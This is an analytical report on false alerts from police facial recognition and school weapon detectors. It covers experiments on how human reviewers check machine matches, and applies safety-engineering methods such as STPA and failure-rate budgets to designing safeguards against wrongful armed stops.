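Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample is very small and no demographic imbalance is statistically significant. Jacques adds that the National Physical Laboratory found the software balanced for ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses.

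A simple calculation makes the imbalance harder to dismiss as chance. If 30% of the people scanned were Black and everyone had the same risk, the probability that eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people is about 1 in 600. If half the people scanned were Black, it is still only about 5%. The force may have used a different test, and two of the ten alerts could have come from the same person. The force deletes the data of people who set off no alert, so it probably has no count of Black passers-by.

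The list may be the cause, because if Black people are overrepresented on it, a Black passer-by has more entries to be confused with. The same happens to men in the earlier example of a mostly male list. This explanation would be consistent with the laboratory's finding, but officers would still stop as many innocent Black people.

### What counts as a correct alert

In London, officers dismissed four of the ten false alerts without stopping anyone, and spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each. In Western Australia, all nine false alerts led to a conversation, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said, as quoted in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). The probability that a false alert gets past the check, $c$ in the formula for injuries, was therefore 0.6 in London and 1 in Western Australia. The numbers are too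 small to conclude that Western Australia's officers were worse at reviewing alerts, and the force there treats the conversation as part of the check.

Blanch said that nobody was arrested or complained after a false alert, and the Metropolitan Police also reports no such arrests. This is encouraging, because a short conversation is a mild response and seems to have corrected every mistake. But 15 mistaken stops could all end without an arrest by chance, even if the true arrest rate for such stops were as high as 18%.

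According to Infobae, Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia told The Guardian that the error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court. If half are not convicted, he would call the error rate 50%. That figure would combine misidentifications with other failed cases, since a court can acquit someone whom the software identified correctly. Convictions are still a useful measure of what the arrests achieved. In London, more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people arrested with the help of live face recognition were charged or cautioned.

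Most alerts in London led to no arrest, with 1,115 more alerts than arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people the system flagged were not wanted. Many of them may have been offenders under court-imposed conditions whom officers wanted to check. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The force can count all 30 alerts as correct because the software matched each face to the right entry. A count of incorrect alerts would also leave out someone whom the software recognised correctly but whose warrant a court had already withdrawn.

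### Scanners and cameras in schools

Evolv's weapon scanners at Baltimore City's school gates handle about 14,000 entries a day, and about 30% of these set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or roughly 750,000 in a 180-day school year. Staff found no weapons in one school year.

The record doesn't show whether pupils left weapons at home because they knew about the scanners, whether the scanners or the staff missed some, or whether nobody would have brought one anyway. The schools could test for misses by sending adults through the gates with dummy weapons and counting how many the staff find. Deterrence is harder to measure, and would require comparing weapons found inside similar schools with and without scanners.

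If a guard only glances into a bag after each alert, 4,200 alerts a day cause queues and some embarrassment. Baltimore County's gun-detecting cameras have raised thousands of alerts, of which fewer than 1% needed police. That would be a much better record if police had responded only to those alerts, but they also responded to the alert at Kenwood, which did not need them. A school district should therefore count every police response to an alert, including those its own reviewers considered unnecessary.

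A missed gun may not appear in an alert log, as at Antioch High School, where there was no alert. ZeroEyes' count of more than 1,000 detected guns, real and fake, is evidence that its cameras and reviewers detect some weapons. To estimate how much safer these detections made anyone, the company would have to separate the real guns from the fake ones and report who was carrying each, whether police already knew, and what happened next.

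### Wrongful arrests after face searches

No agency publishes a national count of Americans wrongly arrested after a face search, so campaigners compile lists from lawsuits and news reports. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 known cases as of June 2026. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

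These counts are minimums. To appear on the list, a person has to learn that a face search led to the arrest and tell a lawyer or a reporter. Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU says some police intentionally avoid making notes about their use of AI. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner, or whose lawyer never hears of the search, will probably not be counted. Cases also take time to become public, so the count for recent years is likely to grow.

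The 16 cases also don't give an error rate, which would require the number of searches and how many of them led to an arrest. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be alarming if police had made 1,000 arrests based on face searches, but a far better record than that of most police methods if they had made a million. An increase from 15 to 16 in three months could mean that mistakes are becoming more common, that police are searching more, or that another victim has found a lawyer.

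The known wrongful arrests come from searches in which detectives use a stored picture to identify an unknown suspect, while the detailed counts from London and Perth come from live cameras. With a live camera, an officer can speak to the person within minutes. A stored-picture search may lead a detective to someone 1,200 miles away, and the detective may apply for a warrant without meeting them. The absence of wrongful arrests in the live-camera records therefore does not show that stored-picture searches are safe.

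British oversight has the same gap. Britain's data protection regulator made three urgent recommendations after auditing the Metropolitan Police, all about facial recognition searches with stored pictures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. HeadTopics' *Police Facial Recognition Oversight Failings Raise Public Confidence Risks* reports the police inspectorate's finding that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number of these searches. Another 22 had sent incomplete audit returns or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

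### The operators' case and the critics' reply

Police argue that the systems find dangerous people who would otherwise stay free, and find them faster than officers could by other means. Some individual cases support this. In Western Australia, one alert led police to a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days, and another to a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences. At the Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras picked out someone whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. The Western Australian trial also located ten people for welfare checks.

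By November 2026 the Metropolitan Police had attributed more than 3,000 arrests since 2024 to live face recognition, and said that more than 2,000 of those arrested had later appeared in court, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. It would be unreasonable to judge the technology only by its mistakes when there have been so many arrests and so few recorded errors. Leaving a violent person at large also harms people, and a false alert in London has usually delayed an innocent person by a few minutes at most.

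It is harder to say how many of these people officers would have found anyway, and how soon. The best evidence on crime comes from Croydon in south London, where the Metropolitan Police mounted fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 170 arrests followed, and crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. But the force chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, as Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes, and when crime in an area is unusually high, it often falls without any intervention. The force had also used live face recognition there before, so the comparison is not simply between periods with and without it. A better test would assign the cameras at random to some of several similar areas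 and compare the results.

The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes does not account for the number of officers involved. To find out whether cameras save police time, one would have to count the officers on each operation and compare their arrests with those the same officers make using a list of addresses and warrants.

Critics say that police are expanding the systems without collecting the data that could show whether they work. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In Western Australia, the police are evaluating their own trial, after announcing that it showed a high level of accuracy. The critics are right about the gaps, although missing data is not evidence of hidden injuries. Without the data,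 neither side can show how the benefits compare with the harm, and only operators can collect most of it.

### What a useful record would contain

The British government's figures for live face recognition at the port of Holyhead are a fairly good record. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists the size of the watchlist, the threshold, the number of faces seen, correct and incorrect alerts, the interventions that followed each kind of alert, and arrests. Readers can therefore compare the results with a laboratory test at the same threshold. Western Australia's summary doesn't allow this comparison because it describes the threshold only as "conservative".

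The Holyhead table has no column for people the system missed. During one three-day deployment, the cameras captured 2,038 faces and the system raised no alerts. This could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or that the system missed everyone who did. Police cannot check afterwards because they delete unmatched faces to protect privacy. They could instead run the College of Policing's test, which puts known people on a special list, and publish the share of them detected alongside the false alerts.

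For each alert, the operator should also record who reviewed it, what they decided, and whether that decision reached everyone who could act on the alert. These records would show where a check failed. At Kenwood, a log of reviewers' decisions alone would have correctly listed the alert as cancelled while police were on their way. Recording the times of the cancellation and the dispatch, along with the names of everyone who received each message, would have revealed the problem.

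Records should state whether officers drew weapons, used handcuffs or injured anyone, because "spoken to" and "detained" are too vague. Records should also give each person's time until release, because a median or an average alone can hide the difference between brief mistakes and a disastrous one. If six people are held for five minutes and a seventh for 163 days, as Angela Lipps was, the median is five minutes and the average is 23 days.

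Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than injuries. The four false alerts that London's officers dismissed are evidence of how well the human check works, and a few hundred such cases would show which kinds of error reviewers usually catch. The West Fargo police's decision not to act on the match with Lipps was a similar near miss. If they had been required to report that decision and the reasons for it to the neighbouring force, the report might have prevented her arrest.

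Public incident databases cannot replace such records while they depend on the news, which rarely covers a five-minute mistaken stop. OECD's *Western Australia Police Deploy Real-Time AI Facial Recognition Cameras* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classified the trial from an article about its launch and noted that no harm had been reported. The operator knows about a mistaken stop the same day but has an interest in playing it down, so an outside auditor needs to be able to compare a sample of the operator's entries with body-camera video and dispatch logs.

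## Experiments on people who check the machine's result

The usual response to concerns about false alerts is to have a person confirm each alert before anyone acts on it. This can make a system safe only if the check brings $c$, the probability that a false alert gets through, close to zero without rejecting too many correct alerts. Psychologists have tested this by showing people software's mistakes and counting how many they catch.

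### How many mistakes people catch

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, searched portraits of about 2,000 people for pairs of strangers that commercial face matchers would wrongly accept. They showed pairs from four products to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one product, nine of them strangers, without knowing what the software had decided.

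Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the strangers who would pass only a lenient threshold, with a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They wrongly accepted 21% of those who would pass a strict threshold, with a false match rate of one in 100,000. A strict threshold removes the pairs that anyone could tell apart and leaves the reviewer with lookalikes.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings therefore carry a hidden risk wherever a person is the safeguard. But stricter settings still improve the system as a whole. Lowering the false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes 99 of every 100 false matches, while the share that people let through rises about two and a half times, so about one-fortieth as many false matches get past both the machine and the person.

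The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. On the imagined shopping street, with 50 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones a day, reviewers like these would pass on about 10.5 false alerts and 0.6 correct ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 1.8% to only 5.4%, so police who acted on every confirmed alert would still stop the wrong person 19 times out of 20. The street's software is also set to one in a million, which is stricter than any setting in the experiment, so its false alerts would probably be harder to spot.

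For the hardest pairs, wrong acceptances varied nearly twofold between products that were about equally accurate on their own. This comparison used only three pairs per product, so a different selection could change the products' ranking. It still suggests that a buyer should test the software and the reviewers together.

Detectives who search stored photographs have a harder task, because the software gives them a list of candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, searched a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs and showed people the eight faces closest to each applicant's. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant. People had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it wasn't there.

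| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. The officers had worked for the passport office for eight years on average, and length of service made no difference to their accuracy. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test that used live people instead of lists. In that test, passport officers accepted 14% of those who presented someone else's photograph.

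According to earlier studies cited in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, more accurate software produces lists with more convincing wrong candidates, and examiners make more mistakes with them. Examiners also do worse with longer lists. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the face that the software had ranked ninth out of 243.

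### How the machine's answer changes the judgement

The 801 volunteers did not know the software's answer, but a real reviewer sees a pair because the software has reported a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 face pairs. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each label was correct for some pairs and wrong for others.

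| Label | Strangers judged to be the same person | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Labels might distract people from the faces, or they might change how much likeness people demand before they accept a match. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two. Let $g$ be the share of genuine pairs that people accept and $w$ the share of strangers that they wrongly accept, and let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

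$$d' = z(g) - z(w), \qquad k = -\frac{z(g)+z(w)}{2}.$$

Here $d'$ measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and $k$ measures how much likeness they demand. With the label "same person", $d'$ was 1.24 and $k$ was 0.05. With "different people", $d'$ was 1.38 and $k$ was 0.27. The difference in $d'$ was within the margin of error, but the difference in $k$ was not. The label therefore shifted the volunteers' threshold, and they demanded less likeness when it was "same person".

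Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result over other evidence. The name is slightly misleading here, because labels from a human had the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels influenced people more when masks covered part of the face, apparently because people rely more on the label when they can see less.

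### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military version of the task. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

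People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator worse at checking its advice, although the experiment only compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

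Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for other differences. The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right.

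Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, and this somewhat favours the training explanation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and so had nothing to change.

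Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice. A manufacturer's unsupported claim of thorough testing would presumably sway them just as much.

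In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid that answered "unknown" whenever a target did not identify itself as friendly. Those who knew how often the aid was right adjusted their reliance on it better than those who had to work this out for themselves.

Rejecting a correct identification can also kill people. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and the crew overrode the result. Accepting wrong identifications contributed to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to errors in the automated identification and partly to crews' practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Telling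 crews to be more sceptical might prevent accidents like those with the Patriot but cause more like the Vincennes shootdown.

### Why people miss the mistakes

Users have little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make the person who checks its results less likely to catch an error.

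People are also more likely to miss impostors when impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants missed about a quarter of the impostors when half of the face pairs included one, and nearly half of them when only a tenth did. The share of impostors at a passport office may be closer to one in 400.

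Reviewers who expect the next alert to be like earlier ones can make opposite mistakes in different systems. Only one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false, so an officer there will expect the next one to be genuine and may not look hard for signs that it isn't. Nearly all of a school gun detector's alerts are false, so its reviewers will expect another harmless object and may dismiss a real gun.

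People rely more on the machine under time pressure. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. After seeing the software's answer, people changed their own answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones. The extra changes were mostly improvements, because the software was usually right. Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of the software's errors that people accepted, but the software made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out a rise.

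Fatigue is a separate problem from low expectation, because a tired reviewer may look carelessly even when expecting errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites face-matching experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting impostors over a single long session. Repeated false alarms probably add to the effect. A guard who has searched a thousand bags and found nothing is likely to hurry both because he is tired and because he expects to find nothing.

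Finally, the reviewer often sees only the picture that misled the software. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's and software's ratings of how alike two pictures of the same person were. The correlation looked weaker for pictures of different people, but the study had only 16 such pairs. People and software therefore share some of their errors, but far from all. At Kenwood, the company's reviewers made the same mistake as the software, but the district's reviewers, who saw the same image, did not.

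### What helps and what doesn't

Selecting people who are good at matching faces looks like the most promising staffing change. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85% in the candidate-list test, and other studies have found that such differences persist from test to test. The specialist examiners scored 21 percentage points higher than the ordinary officers. They missed as many genuine matches as everyone else but were better at rejecting wrong faces, which matters most for preventing mistaken arrests. However, there were only seven specialists, and the experiment could not separate talent from training, feedback and practice with colleagues.

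The evidence for training is weaker. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which instructions to compare particular facial features helped beginners. White, Dunn and colleagues note that some recommended training methods don't improve accuracy, and that nobody had validated the official training guidelines at the time of their paper. The passport officers' results suggest that years on the job don't improve accuracy either.

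Several simple remedies have failed. Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed the on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. Mueller and colleagues told people, truthfully, that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in tests. The software made no mistakes in the experiment, so following it every time would have given a perfect score, but no participant got one.

Making people judge first did not protect well against bias when they could change their answers afterwards. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants always gave their own answer before seeing the software's. Seeing it raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the software alone achieved 92.3%. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on the viewing time. They switched to its answer in 16% of the trials where it was right and 18% of those where it was wrong. The advice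 helped because it was usually right, and participants showed little ability to tell when it was wrong.

A first judgement is more useful if nobody can revise it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which combining the separate ratings of one expert examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the test. The gain depends on the examiner and the algorithm making different mistakes, and using a formula to combine their ratings takes the final decision away from the examiner.

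Showing a similarity score instead of a bare "match" also has a modest benefit. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, 54 people saw scores and 56 saw only yes or no. Both groups were about equally good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but those who saw yes or no became more inclined to say "match" and too confident about borderline pairs. People who saw scores relied less on the software where its result was least certain.

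*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests sending reviewers only the cases near the threshold, where the software made most of its errors. This would spare them long runs of easy pairs, but no one would check the software's confident mistakes, such as mistaking a man for his wanted identical twin.

A second reviewer who sees the same picture may help less than expected. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of people matching faces did no better than the stronger member, or did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The EU's rule that two people must confirm certain matches will therefore help most if the two work separately and have different information.

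Checks that use information from outside the picture have the best record of catching false matches, although the numbers are small. In London and Western Australia, officers who approached people after a false alert apparently cleared all of them by talking to them. A name, an accent or a tattoo can settle a case when two photographs look the same.

### Volunteers, officers and weapon crews

Students are a reasonable substitute for passport officers in these experiments, since both groups performed equally badly, but the task was artificial. Edakoth and colleagues used clear, evenly lit portraits, and three-quarters of their pairs showed two different people, which may have encouraged participants to answer "different". Worse pictures and a long run of genuine matches would probably make real reviewers miss more errors. On the other hand, officers can often see the person and ask for help,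 and they know that a mistake matters.

The gap between experiment and practice is wider for weapon crews. The cadets will become officers, but they were answering an online survey for a small amount of course credit and were in no danger. A crew has radar tracks, flight plans and radio calls as well as a label on a screen, and several people who can object. Its members may also be exhausted and frightened, and may hesitate to contradict a commander. The experiments make it plausible that crews will follow wrong advice some of the time, but the 8% figure is not a usable estimate of how often a warship's crew would do so.

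### A safeguard or someone to blame

Human checks have had some successes. Untrained volunteers rejected about four-fifths of even the hardest false matches. Very few of the alerts from Baltimore County's gun detector needed police, but without reviewers, every alert could have led to an armed response.

Critics reply that the reviewer is mainly there to take the blame. In *On the Role of Latent Design Conditions in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Frey, Rashid and colleagues examined six cases of attacks on industrial equipment, one of them a controlled experiment, and traced every misunderstanding by the operators to the system's design. In one case, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed uranium centrifuges while sending normal readings to the control room, so even careful operators who relied on those readings could not have detected the damage. The researchers classified the causes themselves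 and took some accounts from press reports, so the six cases cannot show how often design is at fault. But the Stuxnet case suggests that reviewers who see only what the system gives them can miss its failures.

In the data, people do catch errors that the software misses, which contradicts the strong version of the critics' claim. The data support a narrower claim, that a reviewer who has two seconds, sees only the misleading picture or cannot stop the response is responsible but has little power to prevent harm. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, could brake but was not watching.

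An operator can test which description fits its own staff. White, Dunn and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work. Inserting known false matches would let the operator estimate $c$, provided the test stops before anyone sends police. The tests should be rare enough to resemble real errors and should continue beyond the first weeks, since staff are still paying attention then.

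## Engineering analysis: from a hazard to design requirements

An operator can measure how often a check fails by planting false alerts among the real ones, but a designer must decide beforehand how often it may fail and what other safeguards to put between an alert and an armed officer. Safety engineers start from the outcome they want to avoid, identify the system states that could cause it, and write requirements that prevent those states or make them rare enough.

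### Rating severity, exposure and the chance to avoid harm

In the classic method, hazard and risk assessment, a team asks what would happen if each of a system's functions did nothing, acted when nobody wanted it to, or acted too late or too strongly. The team then identifies the situations in which such a failure could cause harm. For each situation, it rates how severe the injury would be, how often people are in that situation, and how easily they could still avoid the harm.

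Carmakers do this under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (hard). A table in the standard converts the ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

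Suppose an automatic braking system brings a car almost to a halt on a clear motorway. The driver behind could die (3), motorway driving is common (4), and few drivers could react in time (3), so the function needs level D. If the designers limit the system to brief, mild braking unless two sensors agree, the first and third ratings might fall to 2, which lowers the requirement to level B. The limit on braking then becomes a safety requirement.

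ISO 13849, the standard for machinery controls, uses the same three factors but allows only two ratings for each. A robot arm needs performance level e, the highest, if it can crush a worker who is often within reach and can't get out of the way. If the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to step aside, level d is enough. If a fence also makes it rare for anyone to be within reach, level c is enough.

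These ratings are judgements, and two competent teams can disagree. At Kenwood High School, severity and exposure would both get the top rating, exposure because there are thousands of alerts a year. The chance to avoid harm would depend on whether a frightened teenager keeps still while police point guns at him. The detector and its reviewers would therefore have to meet strict requirements. But the team would not examine how the principal learns that an alert has been cancelled, unless someone had listed "telling people about a cancellation" as a function of the system.

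### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, puts into practice her view that accidents are failures of control. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the purpose: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who can give commands to whom and what feedback each controller receives.
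3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which are the reasons why someone might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) gives four ways in which a command can be hazardous. A controller can fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Slides from the Japanese technology agency IPA give the example of a computer that closes a chemical reactor's water valve while the catalyst valve is open. The description has to include the context, because closing the water valve is harmless when no catalyst is flowing. Reversing the description gives the requirement that the computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

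#### A school gun alert

For a gun alert, the losses are that an innocent person is hurt or detained, and that an attacker meets no response. One hazard is that armed officers approach someone because of an unconfirmed or cancelled alert. Another is that nobody responds to a real gun.

After the incident, Baltimore County Public Schools described a control structure in which alerts from more than 7,000 cameras go to the district's safety staff, who send them to the police if they validate them. There was also a second path, from the principal through the school resource officer to the precinct. The Kenwood alert took this second path, so an analyst who diagrammed only the official structure would have missed it.

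| Command | Not given | Given in the wrong context | Wrong time or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff validate an alert | A real gun gets no response | Police go to a harmless pupil | Police arrive after an attack has begun |
| Safety staff cancel an alert | Police may go to a harmless pupil | A real gun gets no response | Officers have already set out |
| Principal asks for police | She sees a gun that the cameras missed and does not call | She calls about a cancelled alert | She calls about a picture that is 13 minutes old |
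| Dispatcher sends officers | An attacker meets no police | Officers go to a cancelled alert | Nobody recalls the officers after a cancellation |
| Officers detain someone at gunpoint | An armed person walks on | They detain an unarmed pupil | They keep him in handcuffs after finding nothing |

The fourth step is to ask why a principal might call the police about a cancelled alert. The staff might have forgotten to send the cancellation, or the network might have lost it. The principal might have read it and believed she could overrule it, or it might have been sent but not seen, which is what the principal at Kenwood told investigators. IBTimes UK reported that, according to the students' complaint, she never acknowledged the notice. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports that her message to the resource officer said the object might not be a weapon, so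 she had some doubt but did not know the alert had been cancelled.

Each scenario needs a different remedy. A delivery receipt from the phone network would reveal a lost message, but it would be no help with a message that arrived and went unread. For that scenario, the requirements could be:

- Anyone who opens a cancelled alert sees the cancellation in place of the picture.
- An alert that nobody has validated expires after five minutes. The Kenwood alert, issued at 7:04 p.m., would have expired eight minutes before the principal reported it.
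- Every picture carries a reference number, and the dispatcher looks up the alert's current status before sending anyone. A screenshot otherwise looks the same before and after a cancellation.
- A cancellation goes by radio to officers who are already on their way, and they confirm that they have heard it.
- The safety office telephones anyone who can start a police response and has not acknowledged a cancellation within a minute.

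The dispatcher's lookup is probably the most valuable requirement, because both routes to the police pass through the dispatcher. The acknowledgements are the weakest, because 3,000 false alerts a year with 15 recipients each would mean 45,000 cancellations to acknowledge, and many people would soon tap the button without reading. Sending alerts to fewer people, as the inspector general recommended, makes this requirement far easier to meet.

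Letting an alert expire after five minutes also carries a danger, because a real gunman may still be there. Only the authority to send police based on that picture should expire. A principal who sees a gun herself can still call the police, and anyone worried about an expired alert can check the live camera.

These scenarios were easy to find after the accident. Thomas's 2025 slides propose a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help new practitioners, who can get stuck, and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A more convincing test of STPA would be to have teams who don't know about an accident analyse the system as it was beforehand, and count how many find the sequence of events that led to it. STPA also produces no probabilities, so a designer still has to decide how reliable each safeguard needs to be.

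### Integrity levels and performance levels

IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 express reliability as the rate at which a safety function may fail dangerously because of random hardware faults.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 safety integrity level | ISO 13849 performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
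| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | None |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous operation. For functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The range is 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 at level 1 and 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 at level 4.

These bands suit relays, valves and sensors. Manufacturers have made millions of them and know how often they fail, the failures are mostly unrelated, and the rate stays roughly constant for years. An engineer can add up the parts' failure rates, then lower the total to account for duplicate channels and self-tests. Design and software mistakes are different because every copy contains them from the start. For these, IEC 61508 requires stricter reviews, programming rules and tests at each higher level,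 but does not assign a failure rate. Civil aviation's software guidelines take the same approach, according to the NASA paper *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). They deliberately avoid failure probabilities and prescribe how rigorous the development must be.

Recognition errors resemble design mistakes more than worn-out relays. A trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer every time it receives exactly the same image. Pai shows that one can still define a probability of failure by averaging over the images that the network will encounter:

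$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}(x)\,P(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x)$ is 1 if the network gets image $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting that image. The randomness comes entirely from the images. If a school turns a camera towards the setting sun, the failure rate can change tenfold without any change in the software. Heat also makes a relay fail sooner, but engineers have measured by how much, and nobody has a comparable table for sunsets and crisp packets.

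The target is also expressed per hour, while a detector's misses are counted per image. A detector that examines ten images a second examines 36,000 an hour. If every missed image were a separate dangerous failure, staying below 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow about three misses in a trillion images. No detector comes close, and running one for the 30 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the hourly rate is impractical. But a single missed image is rarely dangerous, so an engineer needs a way to convert the rate for the whole function into a rate per image.

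The bands are still useful for judging whether a target is ambitious. If a school district decides to tolerate one wrongful armed stop in ten years, its target is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is slightly too frequent for even the lowest integrity level and would be lenient by the standards of industrial press design.

### A budget for wrongful armed stops

Suppose the district's cameras raise 3,000 false alerts a year. To keep wrongful armed stops to 0.1 a year, its safeguards must let through no more than one false alert in 30,000. A single check that fails 1% of the time lets through 30 a year. If two checks fail independently, both fail on one alert in 10,000, which leaves 0.3 wrongful stops a year, or about one every three years.

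Two checks rarely fail independently. Both reviewers may see the same blurred picture, or both may lose their connection when the same server fails. The simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 describes for duplicate hardware. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each check's failures has a cause that defeats both checks at once, and that the rest are independent. If each check fails with probability $q$, then

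$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2.$$

With $q$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 3.2 wrongful stops a year. The shared causes account for 3 of the 3.2.

| Safeguard | Wrongful armed stops a year |
|---|---|
| One check | 30 |
| Two independent checks | 0.3 |
| Two checks that share 10% of their failure causes | 3.2 |
| Three checks that share 10% of their failure causes | 3.0 |
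| Target | 0.1 |

Adding a third check of the same kind helps almost not at all, because the shared causes make it fail too. Three checks would meet the target only if they shared no more than about 0.3% of their failure causes.

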